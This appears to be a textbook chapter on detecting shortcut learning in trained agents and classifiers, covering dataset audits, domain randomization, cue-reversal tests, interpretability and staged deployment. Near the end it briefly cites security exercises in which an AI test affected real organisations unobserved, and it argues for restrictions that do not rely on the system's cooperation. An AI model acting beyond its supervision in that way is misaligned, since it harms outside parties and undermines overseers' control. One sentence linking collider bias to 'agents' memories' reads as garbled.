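### Ranking the recorded attributes

A data audit can check the photographs for possible shortcuts if somebody has recorded facts about them. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that ranks such facts by how likely a model is to use them as shortcuts. The method needs the data *X*, such as images, the labels *Y* that a model must predict, and recorded attributes *A*, such as the patient's age or the camera.

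An attribute is a risk only if it says something about the label and a model can work it out from the data. G-AUDIT measures these separately. Utility is the information that the attribute gives about the label,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where *H* is again entropy. Detectability is MI(A; Â), where *Â* is a model's prediction of the attribute from the data. The procedure is as follows:

1. Calculate the utility of each attribute from the labels and records, which requires no training.
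2. Divide the data into parts. Train a model to predict the attribute from all but one part, and use it on the remaining part. Repeat until every example has a prediction.
3. Compare the predictions with the records to get the detectability.
4. Ask experts about the attributes that score high on both.

The second step can go wrong if the attribute is related to the label. If patients with skin cancer are older on average, a model that recognises cancer could predict age fairly well without detecting any sign of age. The group therefore trains separate predictors for cancerous and harmless cases when the disease causes what appears in the image.

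When the data help cause the label, separate predictors would introduce collider bias, which also affected agents' memories. For example, among intensive-care patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease.

### Year and image size in skin photographs

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with cancerous or harmless as the label.

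| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe the photograph instead of the patient. They are probably proxies for the clinic or the type of camera. The group had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, but a network could still predict the original height from traces that resizing had not removed.

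A utility as small as 0.05 corresponds to a mark that matches the label about 63% of the time in a dataset with equal numbers of each label. To estimate the possible harm, the group added an obvious artificial mark to the images and varied how often it matched the label. They trained models on these images and tested them on images where the mark always matched the wrong label. At the utilities in the table, the models' AUC fell by up to about 0.2. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random cancerous image above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. This test is close to a worst case, since real traces are harder to see than the mark and their correlation with the label rarely reverses completely.

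The zero for skin colour means only that knowing a patient's skin colour does not help predict the label in this dataset. A model could still make more mistakes on some skin colours than on others.

The audit identifies possible shortcuts, and further tests have to show whether a model uses them. A network that Drenkow and colleagues trained to diagnose the lesions retained information about the year and image height but may not have used it. The method's forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), provides more direct evidence. It planted artifacts in medical images, trained hundreds of models, and found that the audit reliably identified artifacts that biased the models, including some that were almost invisible.

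G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In records of intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. If staff measure some things only in certain patients, a missing value can itself help predict who dies.

### What a data audit misses

An audit can rank only attributes that somebody recorded. The light on the wall in the earlier example has a utility of 0.71 bits, which would put it near the top of any list, but nobody would have recorded it. Recording more about each episode, such as the room, the time, the camera and the software version, takes little effort and lets an audit rank more attributes.

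The audit also cannot distinguish shortcuts from features the agent should use. In the same example, the obstacle's position has a utility of 1 bit and is fairly easy to detect, but the agent should use it. G-AUDIT scores attributes one at a time, so it can miss two that predict the label only in combination.

Other methods search for shortcuts in the numerical representations that a network makes of images. *ShortKit-ML* compares twelve such methods on artificial data. Three reported shortcuts even when the data contained none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms, but would also have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five methods detected.

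### Jakobi's theory

Developers who build their own simulator can start from the features that should matter instead of searching for those that should not. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, worked out how to do this at the University of Sussex, where Thompson was evolving his circuits. He wanted to evolve robot controllers in simulation that would also work on real robots. Every simulator leaves out much of the world and models the rest inaccurately, and he proposed a remedy for each fault:

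1. List the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour needs, and model them. He called this list the base set. Everything else in the simulator is an implementation detail.
2. Vary every implementation detail at random from trial to trial, so widely that no controller can succeed reliably by using it.
3. Vary the base set slightly as well, enough to cover the errors in the model but not so much that no successful controller evolves.

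Implementation details can be hard to notice. A programmer may know only that a sensor gives readings between 0 and 13, but the program still has to produce a particular reading. If it always produces 7, a controller can come to rely on that value. The range belongs to the base set, and the choice of 7 is an implementation detail.

The variation has to come between trials as well as within them. In earlier experiments for *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers in simulation with three levels of sensor and motor noise: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. The measured amount gave the best match between simulation and reality. Jakobi later explained that when the noise was doubled, some controllers evolved to use the noise itself. They did well in simulation, where the extra noise was always present, but failed badly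 on the robot.

### A maze and a triangle

Jakobi tried his method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. It had to drive down a corridor, pass a lamp on one side, and turn towards that side at a junction further on. His simulator had no junction, so when the robot reached the end of the first corridor, the program moved it into the middle of a second one, facing the wall. The infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so the main difference from a real maze was behind the robot, where there was a wall instead of an opening. He made the readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, and controllers evolved that ignored them.

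The simulator took about 300 lines of code, and a controller evolved in four hours. On a real robot, the same number of trials would have taken more than 17 months. The controller turned the correct way in all 60 real trials. In 20 of those the corridor was 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

The other robot was a camera on a gantry, which had to approach a white triangle instead of a white square. Controllers that researchers had previously evolved on the gantry itself were about 80% reliable in suitable light but failed completely under lamps that flashed at different rates. Jakobi's simulator left out the lamps and specified only that a pixel showing a black wall had a brightness of 0 to 13 and one showing a white shape had 14 or 15. The method for generating values within those ranges changed from trial to trial, and pixels showing the floor or ceiling could have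 any value. Under the flashing lamps, the controller evolved in this simulator reached the triangle in 195 of 200 trials, and one of the five failures occurred while Jakobi was blocking the light.

The results are impressive, but each comes from a single controller. He did not evolve comparison controllers in the same simulators without the random variation, so we cannot tell from the trials how much the variation contributed. For the gantry, he also changed the type of network, because the original type never succeeded in the simulator with random variation.

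Jakobi retold the tank legend, with morning and afternoon photographs, as a mistake that his method would prevent. It would prevent this one only if the programmer remembered to vary the light, and Jakobi conceded that identifying the implementation details is the hardest part. A person can check a 300-line simulator for them, but modern simulators are far larger. In Habitat, the method would have made agents slide along walls in some trials and stop in others, but only if someone had realised that sliding was an implementation detail. Jakobi also acknowledged that the method prevents controllers from exploiting useful physical effects that nobody listed, such as those Thompson's tone detector used.

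### Domain randomization

Roboticists now use much the same idea, called domain randomization. Unlike Jakobi, who began by listing what to keep, they usually begin with a list of things to vary. According to *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026), they typically vary masses and sizes when the physics matters, and textures, lighting and field of view when the robot uses a camera. The simulator draws new values for each episode, while older methods of robust control fixed a set of variations at the start.

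*Physical AI* writes the goal as finding the policy π that maximises

E[J(π; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p,

where ξ is one setting of the simulator, *J* is the reward the policy can expect there, and *p* is the range of settings that the engineers chose. Because this is an average, a policy can do well overall and fail in uncommon settings. The survey therefore recommends reporting results for groups of settings as well.

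A drawback of varying physical settings during training is that the policy often becomes more cautious. For example, a robot that cannot detect whether the floor is slippery may walk slowly on every floor. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone balanced a pendulum. Varying the drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% lowered the reward during training from 428 to 398. In 1,000 test episodes with varied settings, the policy trained with variation scored 643 and the one trained without it scored 440. The test used simulated variations of the same kind as the training, so it is weak evidence of how the policy would perform on a real drone.

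Ranges can be too narrow or too wide. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking humanoid robot. The average error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. Results for sideways speed and turning hardly differed, so a developer who measured only those would have had little reason to choose one set over another.

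### Choosing what to vary

Even wide ranges may not include the real robot. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that the results depend heavily on which parameters engineers vary and how far, which they usually have to work out by hand. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises measuring the robot as accurately as is practical and varying only what remains uncertain. This advice suits properties like mass and friction, which affect how the robot should move, but it suits incidental cues less well, because a policy should ignore the colour of the wall however precisely someone has measured it.

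*Physical AI* describes automatic domain randomization, which widens each parameter's range whenever the policy does well enough in the current one. This avoids starting with a task that is too hard to learn, but engineers still have to supply the list of parameters.

Some parameters matter much more than others. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trained vision-language-action models in simulation and tested them on real robots. Varying only the background or lighting helped modestly, varying the camera's position or the table's height helped more, and varying everything worked best. The camera result fits the LIBERO results for moved cameras.

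*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) varied fewer parameters than a comparable project but over wider ranges, which made tuning easier. It found no clear benefit from varying how strongly the motors responded. In simulation, its policies performed about equally well with or without randomization during training, so the simulated scores gave little guidance on what to vary. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends a more informative test, which is to keep some parameter settings, sensor conditions and delays out of training and see how well the policy handles them.

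## Checks on the trained agent before deployment

An agent can still learn a shortcut after developers have checked its environment, because those checks cover only the cues that somebody recorded or varied. After training, developers can test the agent itself by changing a cue and watching what it does, comparing it with copies trained in the same way, examining its internal workings, or trying it out under supervision.

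### Breaking the correlation

The most direct test changes a suspected cue and leaves everything else alone, as Langosco's group did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. Sometimes the existing test data contain the necessary cases. In the earlier example, the light on the wall points to the wrong side in 5% of episodes, or about 50 of 1,000 held-out episodes. An agent that follows the light fails in all 50, compared with about 5 for an agent that follows the obstacle. Sorting the episodes by whether the light was right reveals the first agent's reliance on it, even though that agent has the higher total score.

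If the cue and the goal rarely disagree, developers have to create episodes in which they do. Suppose they disagree in a share *d* of episodes, and the agent fails in a share *f* of those and in no others. The chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* episodes is

1 − (1 − df)ⁿ,

so a 95% chance requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − df).

When the cue and the goal disagree in every episode, *d* is 1. The table compares such targeted episodes with ordinary ones, in which the two disagree 1% of the time.

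| Failure rate when cue and goal disagree | Targeted episodes needed | Ordinary episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 598 |
| 20% | 14 | 1,497 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,990 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,956 |

The number of trips can determine whether a test is practical on a real robot. Trips in the Habitat study took about six minutes each, so 14 targeted trips would take less than an hour and a half, while 1,497 ordinary ones would take about 150 hours.

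Fourteen episodes without a failure are weak evidence that the agent is sound. An agent that fails in 5% of disagreements would pass all 14 about half the time. As a rule of thumb, *n* episodes without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 such episodes to show that the rate is below 1%.

A single failure after the cue is changed doesn't show that the cue was responsible, because most agents sometimes fail anyway. If an agent fails in 10% of ordinary episodes and 20% of altered ones, developers need about 200 of each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. In a simulator, they can use fewer episodes by running each one twice with the same random numbers and changing only the cue, so any difference in the agent's actions must come from the cue.

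### Searching for states that depend on a shortcut

These tests assume that someone has chosen a cue and a place to test it. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) partly automates that choice for reinforcement learning agents. It also addresses a common ambiguity about whether an agent failed in an altered environment because it relied on a shortcut or because the alteration made the task impossible.

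The method has four steps:

1. Find the critical states, where the agent's own estimate of future reward is at least as high as in any state it could reach next. These are usually moments when the agent is about to complete part of its task.
2. Train one network that contains a separate policy for each of several sets of features, much as de Haan and colleagues did for imitators.
3. From each critical state, create altered worlds by setting one feature to a different value. Keep a world only if the agent has rarely or never met that combination of features.
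4. Run the agent and the comparison policies for a few steps in each altered world. Flag the state if one of the comparison policies does much better than the agent.

If a policy without access to some feature succeeds where the agent fails, that feature probably misled the agent. When the alteration has made the task impossible, every policy fails, so the method flags nothing.

For the third step, Gajcin and Dusparic defined the novelty of a state as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times it appears in a record of the agent's experience, or as 1 if it never appears. They kept only states with a novelty above 0.9, which are those that appeared at most once, since two appearances lower the novelty to 0.71.

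De Haan and colleagues looked for one set of causes that applied throughout a task, whereas Gajcin and Dusparic allow the right features to differ between situations. In their medical example, arm pain should not influence the treatment of a patient known to be having a heart attack, but it matters for a patient with an injured arm.

### A taxi and a traffic light

The researchers tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The agent observes the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination. They added a description of the passenger that strongly correlated with the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so that the agent had to rely on the description.

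In the second world, the agent drives a car towards a traffic light, behind another vehicle that normally obeys the light. The researchers scrambled the light's colour during training, and the agent learned to go when the vehicle in front went.

They then used the results to choose better features for each situation and trained a corrected agent in each world.

| World | Agent | Critical states | Altered worlds per critical state | States flagged |
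|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Confused | 16 | 8.81 | 4 |
| Taxi | Corrected | 16 | 8.43 | 0 |
| Traffic | Confused | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| Traffic | Corrected | 1 | 15 | 0 |

The four flagged taxi states were the moments before dropping off a passenger at each of the four possible destinations. The method correctly did not flag the pickup states, since the agent doesn't need to know the destination yet. In the traffic world, it flagged the state at the light. When the vehicle in front drove through a red light, the agent followed it, while a policy that could not see the vehicle's behavior stopped. The policy without that information would be unsafe to use for the whole journey, because the agent needs to watch the vehicle to avoid hitting it.

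The method found exactly the faults the researchers had planted, but they had made the task easy because each confused agent had no usable alternative to the cue. An agent trained normally in the taxi world would see both the description and the true destination, and might rely partly on each. The researchers did not test such an agent, so the study does not show how often the method would miss a partial dependence or raise a false alarm.

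Knowing the answer also helped the researchers choose comparison policies. The taxi world has five features and therefore 32 possible feature sets, and they trained policies on four of them. The traffic world has six features and 64 sets, and they trained policies on three. In both worlds, they included a set without the misleading cue. Without a comparison policy that avoids the shortcut, the method has nothing to compare the agent with and cannot flag the state.

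The corrected traffic agent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the vehicle in front sometimes ran the red light during its training. That change alone could have taught the agent not to follow other vehicles through red lights, just as moving a few coins helped in CoinRun.

Gajcin and Dusparic describe their work as exploratory. They inspected the flagged worlds by hand to work out where the agent should use other features, and they name scaling up as a main future task. Like the search de Haan and colleagues used, their method needs separate features, which camera images don't provide.

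### Reversing a correlation in camera images

When an agent's input is images, researchers can change the images themselves. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) did this in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, with agents that saw only images. They used four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking, spinning an object with a finger, and making a one-legged robot stand.

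Each task had two versions of the body. For example, one cart was narrow with a long pole and the other was wide with a short pole. The two versions moved differently and required different control. In training, both were equally common, but the first was blue in 95% of its episodes and green in the rest, while the second was green in 95% and blue in the rest. The test either reversed these percentages or made both colours equally likely for both bodies.

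It helps to calculate how often an agent would identify the body correctly if it used only one feature.

| What the agent uses | Training | Colour random | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reversing the correlation lowers performance more than randomising the colours does, so it reveals a weak dependence in fewer episodes. Random colours are closer to what the agent might meet if the correlation disappeared.

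Shape was the more reliable feature, unlike the obstacle in the example of the light, and an agent that used shape would have earned more in training. But every standard method that had learned a task reasonably well did worse when the correlation changed. Many of these methods had also fallen short of the best possible score in training, because they handled the rare colour combinations badly. A developer who knew the best possible score could have taken the shortfall as a warning.

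In this test, Dunion and colleagues used only colours and bodies that the agents had already seen, in combinations that had occurred in 5% of training episodes. The images were therefore familiar to the agents, unlike images of Pong with the opponent's paddle hidden.

The group kept training the agents after the switch. Some eventually recovered, but others never learned to do well under the new correlation. Developers who plan to fix a shortcut with more training should therefore check that it worked.

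Dunion and colleagues also tested a remedy. Their network summarises each image as a list of numbers. If one number mixes colour with pole length, a change of colour alters it and the agent may no longer recognise the pole. A simple solution would be to make all the numbers independent, but colour and length really are correlated in training, so this would remove useful information. The group instead required each number zⁿ to be independent of the others, z⁻ⁿ, once its own previous value and the agent's last action *a* are known:

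I(zⁿₜ; z⁻ⁿₜ | zⁿₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) = 0.

To enforce this, a second network learns to tell apart real lists and lists in which the group has swapped some numbers between similar moments. The first network learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. Adding this method to SVEA, a standard algorithm, raised its average score immediately after the switch by 77%, though training took 67% longer.

The group also tested the trained agents with the cart and pole in 216 colours, without further training. The scores are averages over five training runs.

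| Colour | SVEA | SVEA with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 166 ± 14 | 379 ± 70 |
| Average over all colours | 220 ± 27 | 692 ± 166 |
| Best | 589 ± 87 | 834 ± 106 |

The average for SVEA is close to its worst score, so most of the colours disrupted it badly. The remedy helped but left a large gap between colours and a wide spread between runs. Colour is also a simple cue. Background videos and camera angles are common problems for real robots, but the group leaves them to later work.

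### Copies that differ only in the random seed

The wide spread between runs is another reason to train more than one agent. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argued more generally that many different policies can get the same score on held-out data, and that the usual training procedure does not determine which one developers get. The result can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

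Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies had nearly identical accuracy on the usual test, but their results differed much more on altered photographs, such as pixelated ones. The researchers also trained several copies of a network to detect eye disease from retinal photographs. These copies did about equally well on camera types in the training data, but their results varied more on a type that was missing from it.

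Agents vary in the same way, as the study of colour and shape in mazes found across hundreds of copies. A handful of copies may not include any that rely on a shortcut. If 10% of training runs produce such an agent, five runs have a 41% chance of including one, and it takes 29 runs to reach a 95% chance. Most developers can't afford to train a large model 29 times, but they can vary the seed in a short final stage of training. Copies made this way share everything the model learned earlier, including its shortcuts.

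Comparing copies can also help developers find a cue they had not suspected. They can run all the copies in a wide range of conditions and look for situations where the copies choose different actions. If half of the copies turn left in one room and half turn right, something about that room deserves attention. Developers do not need to know the correct action, so they can use any recordings they have.

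Agreement among the copies is much less informative, because they may all have learned the same shortcut. The CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level in all ten training runs, so comparing them would not have revealed the shortcut.

It is reasonable to deploy the copy that does best in stress tests, but its score will be partly due to luck, especially if there were many copies and few test episodes. Developers need a second set of stress tests to estimate how well the chosen copy will do.

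### Removing inputs and mapping their influence

Developers can also examine how an agent gets from its input to its action. The simplest approach is an input ablation, which covers or blanks out part of the input. Because a blank region can itself disrupt an agent's behavior, replacing the region with something ordinary, such as the same part of another image, is usually better.

Ablation can miss a cue when two features carry the same information. Suppose an agent turns left if either the light or the obstacle indicates left. When both do, removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Thompson had a similar problem when he froze the cells of his tone detector one at a time. Developers should therefore test combinations of features as well as single ones.

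An attribution map estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One common method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input x′, such as a black image, and gradually turns it into the real input *x*. The contribution of pixel *i* is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where *F* is the network's output and α runs from 0 to 1 as the real image appears. The contributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the output. Dunion and colleagues used this method to see what each number in their network's summary responded to. With SVEA alone, a single number could respond to many parts of the picture. With their remedy, some numbers responded mainly to the length of the pole.

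Such a map can reveal a cue that nobody had thought to vary. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) reports an example from Case Western Reserve University, which Redad Mehdi and colleagues published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. The networks analysed X-ray diffraction patterns to estimate the proportions of two kinds of crystal, alpha and beta, in a titanium alloy called Ti-6Al-4V. When X-rays hit a crystal, its regular layers of atoms scatter them strongly at certain angles, producing strong signals called Bragg reflections.

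Mehdi and colleagues compared two networks that first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and finished training on 250 experimental diffraction patterns. In between, one of them also trained on simulated patterns. The two were similarly accurate in conventional tests, but attention maps and robustness tests showed that the network without simulated training relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied mainly on the Bragg reflections.

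Noise has no physical connection to the proportions of the crystals, so the correlation must have come from the way the data were produced or selected. With only 250 patterns, even a small difference in how someone recorded certain samples might be enough to create it. The comparison shows why it is useful to combine maps with robustness tests. The map suggested what the network was using, and the tests showed that its accuracy depended on that feature. Because the researchers had both, the comparison does not show that the maps alone would have been convincing.

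### When a map misleads

A map is harder to interpret when every feature it highlights has some connection to the answer. *SPEAR* (2026) also compares two accurate networks that find the position of one particular peak in X-ray diffraction data. The ordinary network gave weight to nearly all of the prominent peaks, roughly in proportion to their height. The network trained with a constraint on its attention gave weight mainly to that one peak.

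The first network was not necessarily using a shortcut, even though the second map looks better. The spacing of the atoms determines where the peaks appear, so the other peaks can contain real information about the position of the one that matters. Using them is safe only if that relationship holds for new samples, and no map of the old samples can show whether it will.

The constraint also rewards a network for producing a tidy attention map, so the map is poor evidence on its own. *SPEAR* strengthens its case with SHAP, an established method that estimates each input's contribution by comparing many combinations of inputs. The SHAP results were similarly concentrated on the relevant peak.

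Medical imaging provides a clearer case of heat maps that look right for the wrong reason. The Russian article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) describes how researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited four models that analyse chest X-rays. They compared the models' heat maps with regions that radiologists had marked in three public datasets and in an additional group of patients with a collapsed lung. MAIRA-2 matched the radiologists best, followed by MedGemma-4B and two versions of LLaVA.

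The group then compared the heat maps with simple templates that show where a disease appears on average. In typical cases, the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates, so a model could have highlighted the usual place without finding anything in the patient's image. The evidence that MAIRA-2 and MedGemma could locate a disease from the image came only from unusual cases, where the disease was somewhere else.

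Cases where the disease is in an unusual place work like the misplaced coins in CoinRun. When the disease is in its usual place, a map based on the image looks much like a map based on the average patient. Developers can easily make the same comparison for other systems by checking whether an input's own map matches it better than an average map does.

Radiologists rated the plausibility of heat maps in 124 cases. Their ratings differed from the automatic score, partly because a broad highlighted area can look clinically sensible without being precise. The maps of the Pong agents were also plausible. Plausibility is therefore a poor test of whether a map describes what the model used.

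### Features inside the network

A network can also represent a cue internally in a form that no map of the input makes obvious, so researchers try to work out what individual neurons, or patterns of activity across many neurons, respond to. If they found a neuron that responded to the light on the wall, they could test that cue even if no one had suspected it beforehand.

Interpreting a network's internals has long been difficult, but there are signs of progress. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that networks seem opaque largely because researchers have used poor tools and too little imagination. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using recent AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have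 one main meaning.

The sample is large enough to make the estimate accurate to within about 4 percentage points, if Cammarata's interpretations are right. But an interpretation that fits every example so far may still be wrong. In one of his cases, a neuron in an image network responded to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, which seemed an arbitrary combination. Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed objects, which also explained why it responded to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He needed new examples to choose between the two interpretations.

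Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such work can guarantee a complete understanding, because a neuron with a harmless meaning can contribute to something else in combination with others. For example, an agent may represent the room, the time of day and the position of an object in separate neurons, and combine them into a shortcut that can't be found by examining each neuron alone.

Finding a feature also doesn't show that the agent acts on it, as with the traces of image size in the skin photographs. To find out, researchers have to change the agent's internal activity and check whether its output changes, as Zhang and colleagues did with π0.5. Internal inspection is therefore most useful for choosing which interventions to make.

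### Trials in the real setting

Even thorough tests leave out conditions that nobody thought of, so developers often introduce a system in stages. At first, it may only recommend actions while a person does the work. Next, it acts while a person supervises, ready to take over. Later, it works alone in a few places, and developers expand its use if nothing goes wrong.

Recommendations alone can give developers false confidence. The driving network that relied on the brake light would recommend the right action nearly every time while a human drove, so developers cannot skip the supervised stage even if the recommendations look good.

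The trial also needs enough different places, not just enough episodes. Yesil (2026), in *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy*, reports that networks trained on photoacoustic images, which are made by using light to produce sound waves in tissue, can reach high diagnostic accuracy by identifying the machine that took the picture. Testing on a thousand patients scanned with a machine from the training data would not reveal this. If such a network fails at one hospital in five, a trial needs 14 randomly chosen hospitals for a 95% chance of including one where it fails. The calculation is the same as for episodes, except that each hospital counts once, however many patients it treats.

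Supervision limits the harm from a failure only if the supervisor notices in time and can stop the system. Anthropic's security exercises showed that a test can affect real organisations without anyone watching. A trial therefore needs restrictions that do not depend on the system's cooperation, such as a speed limit for a robot or a blocked network connection for a software agent.

Real trials can break a correlation that no one suspected, which targeted interventions can do only by luck. But this happens only if the relevant condition changes during the trial. A cue that fails in 1% of ordinary episodes, and causes an accident in a fifth of those, would stay hidden in more than half of 300-episode trials. Maps, internal features and disagreements between copies may point to such a cue earlier. Developers then have to change the cue deliberately to find out whether the agent depends on it.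 If the search turns up nothing, that is only weak evidence that no such cue exists.
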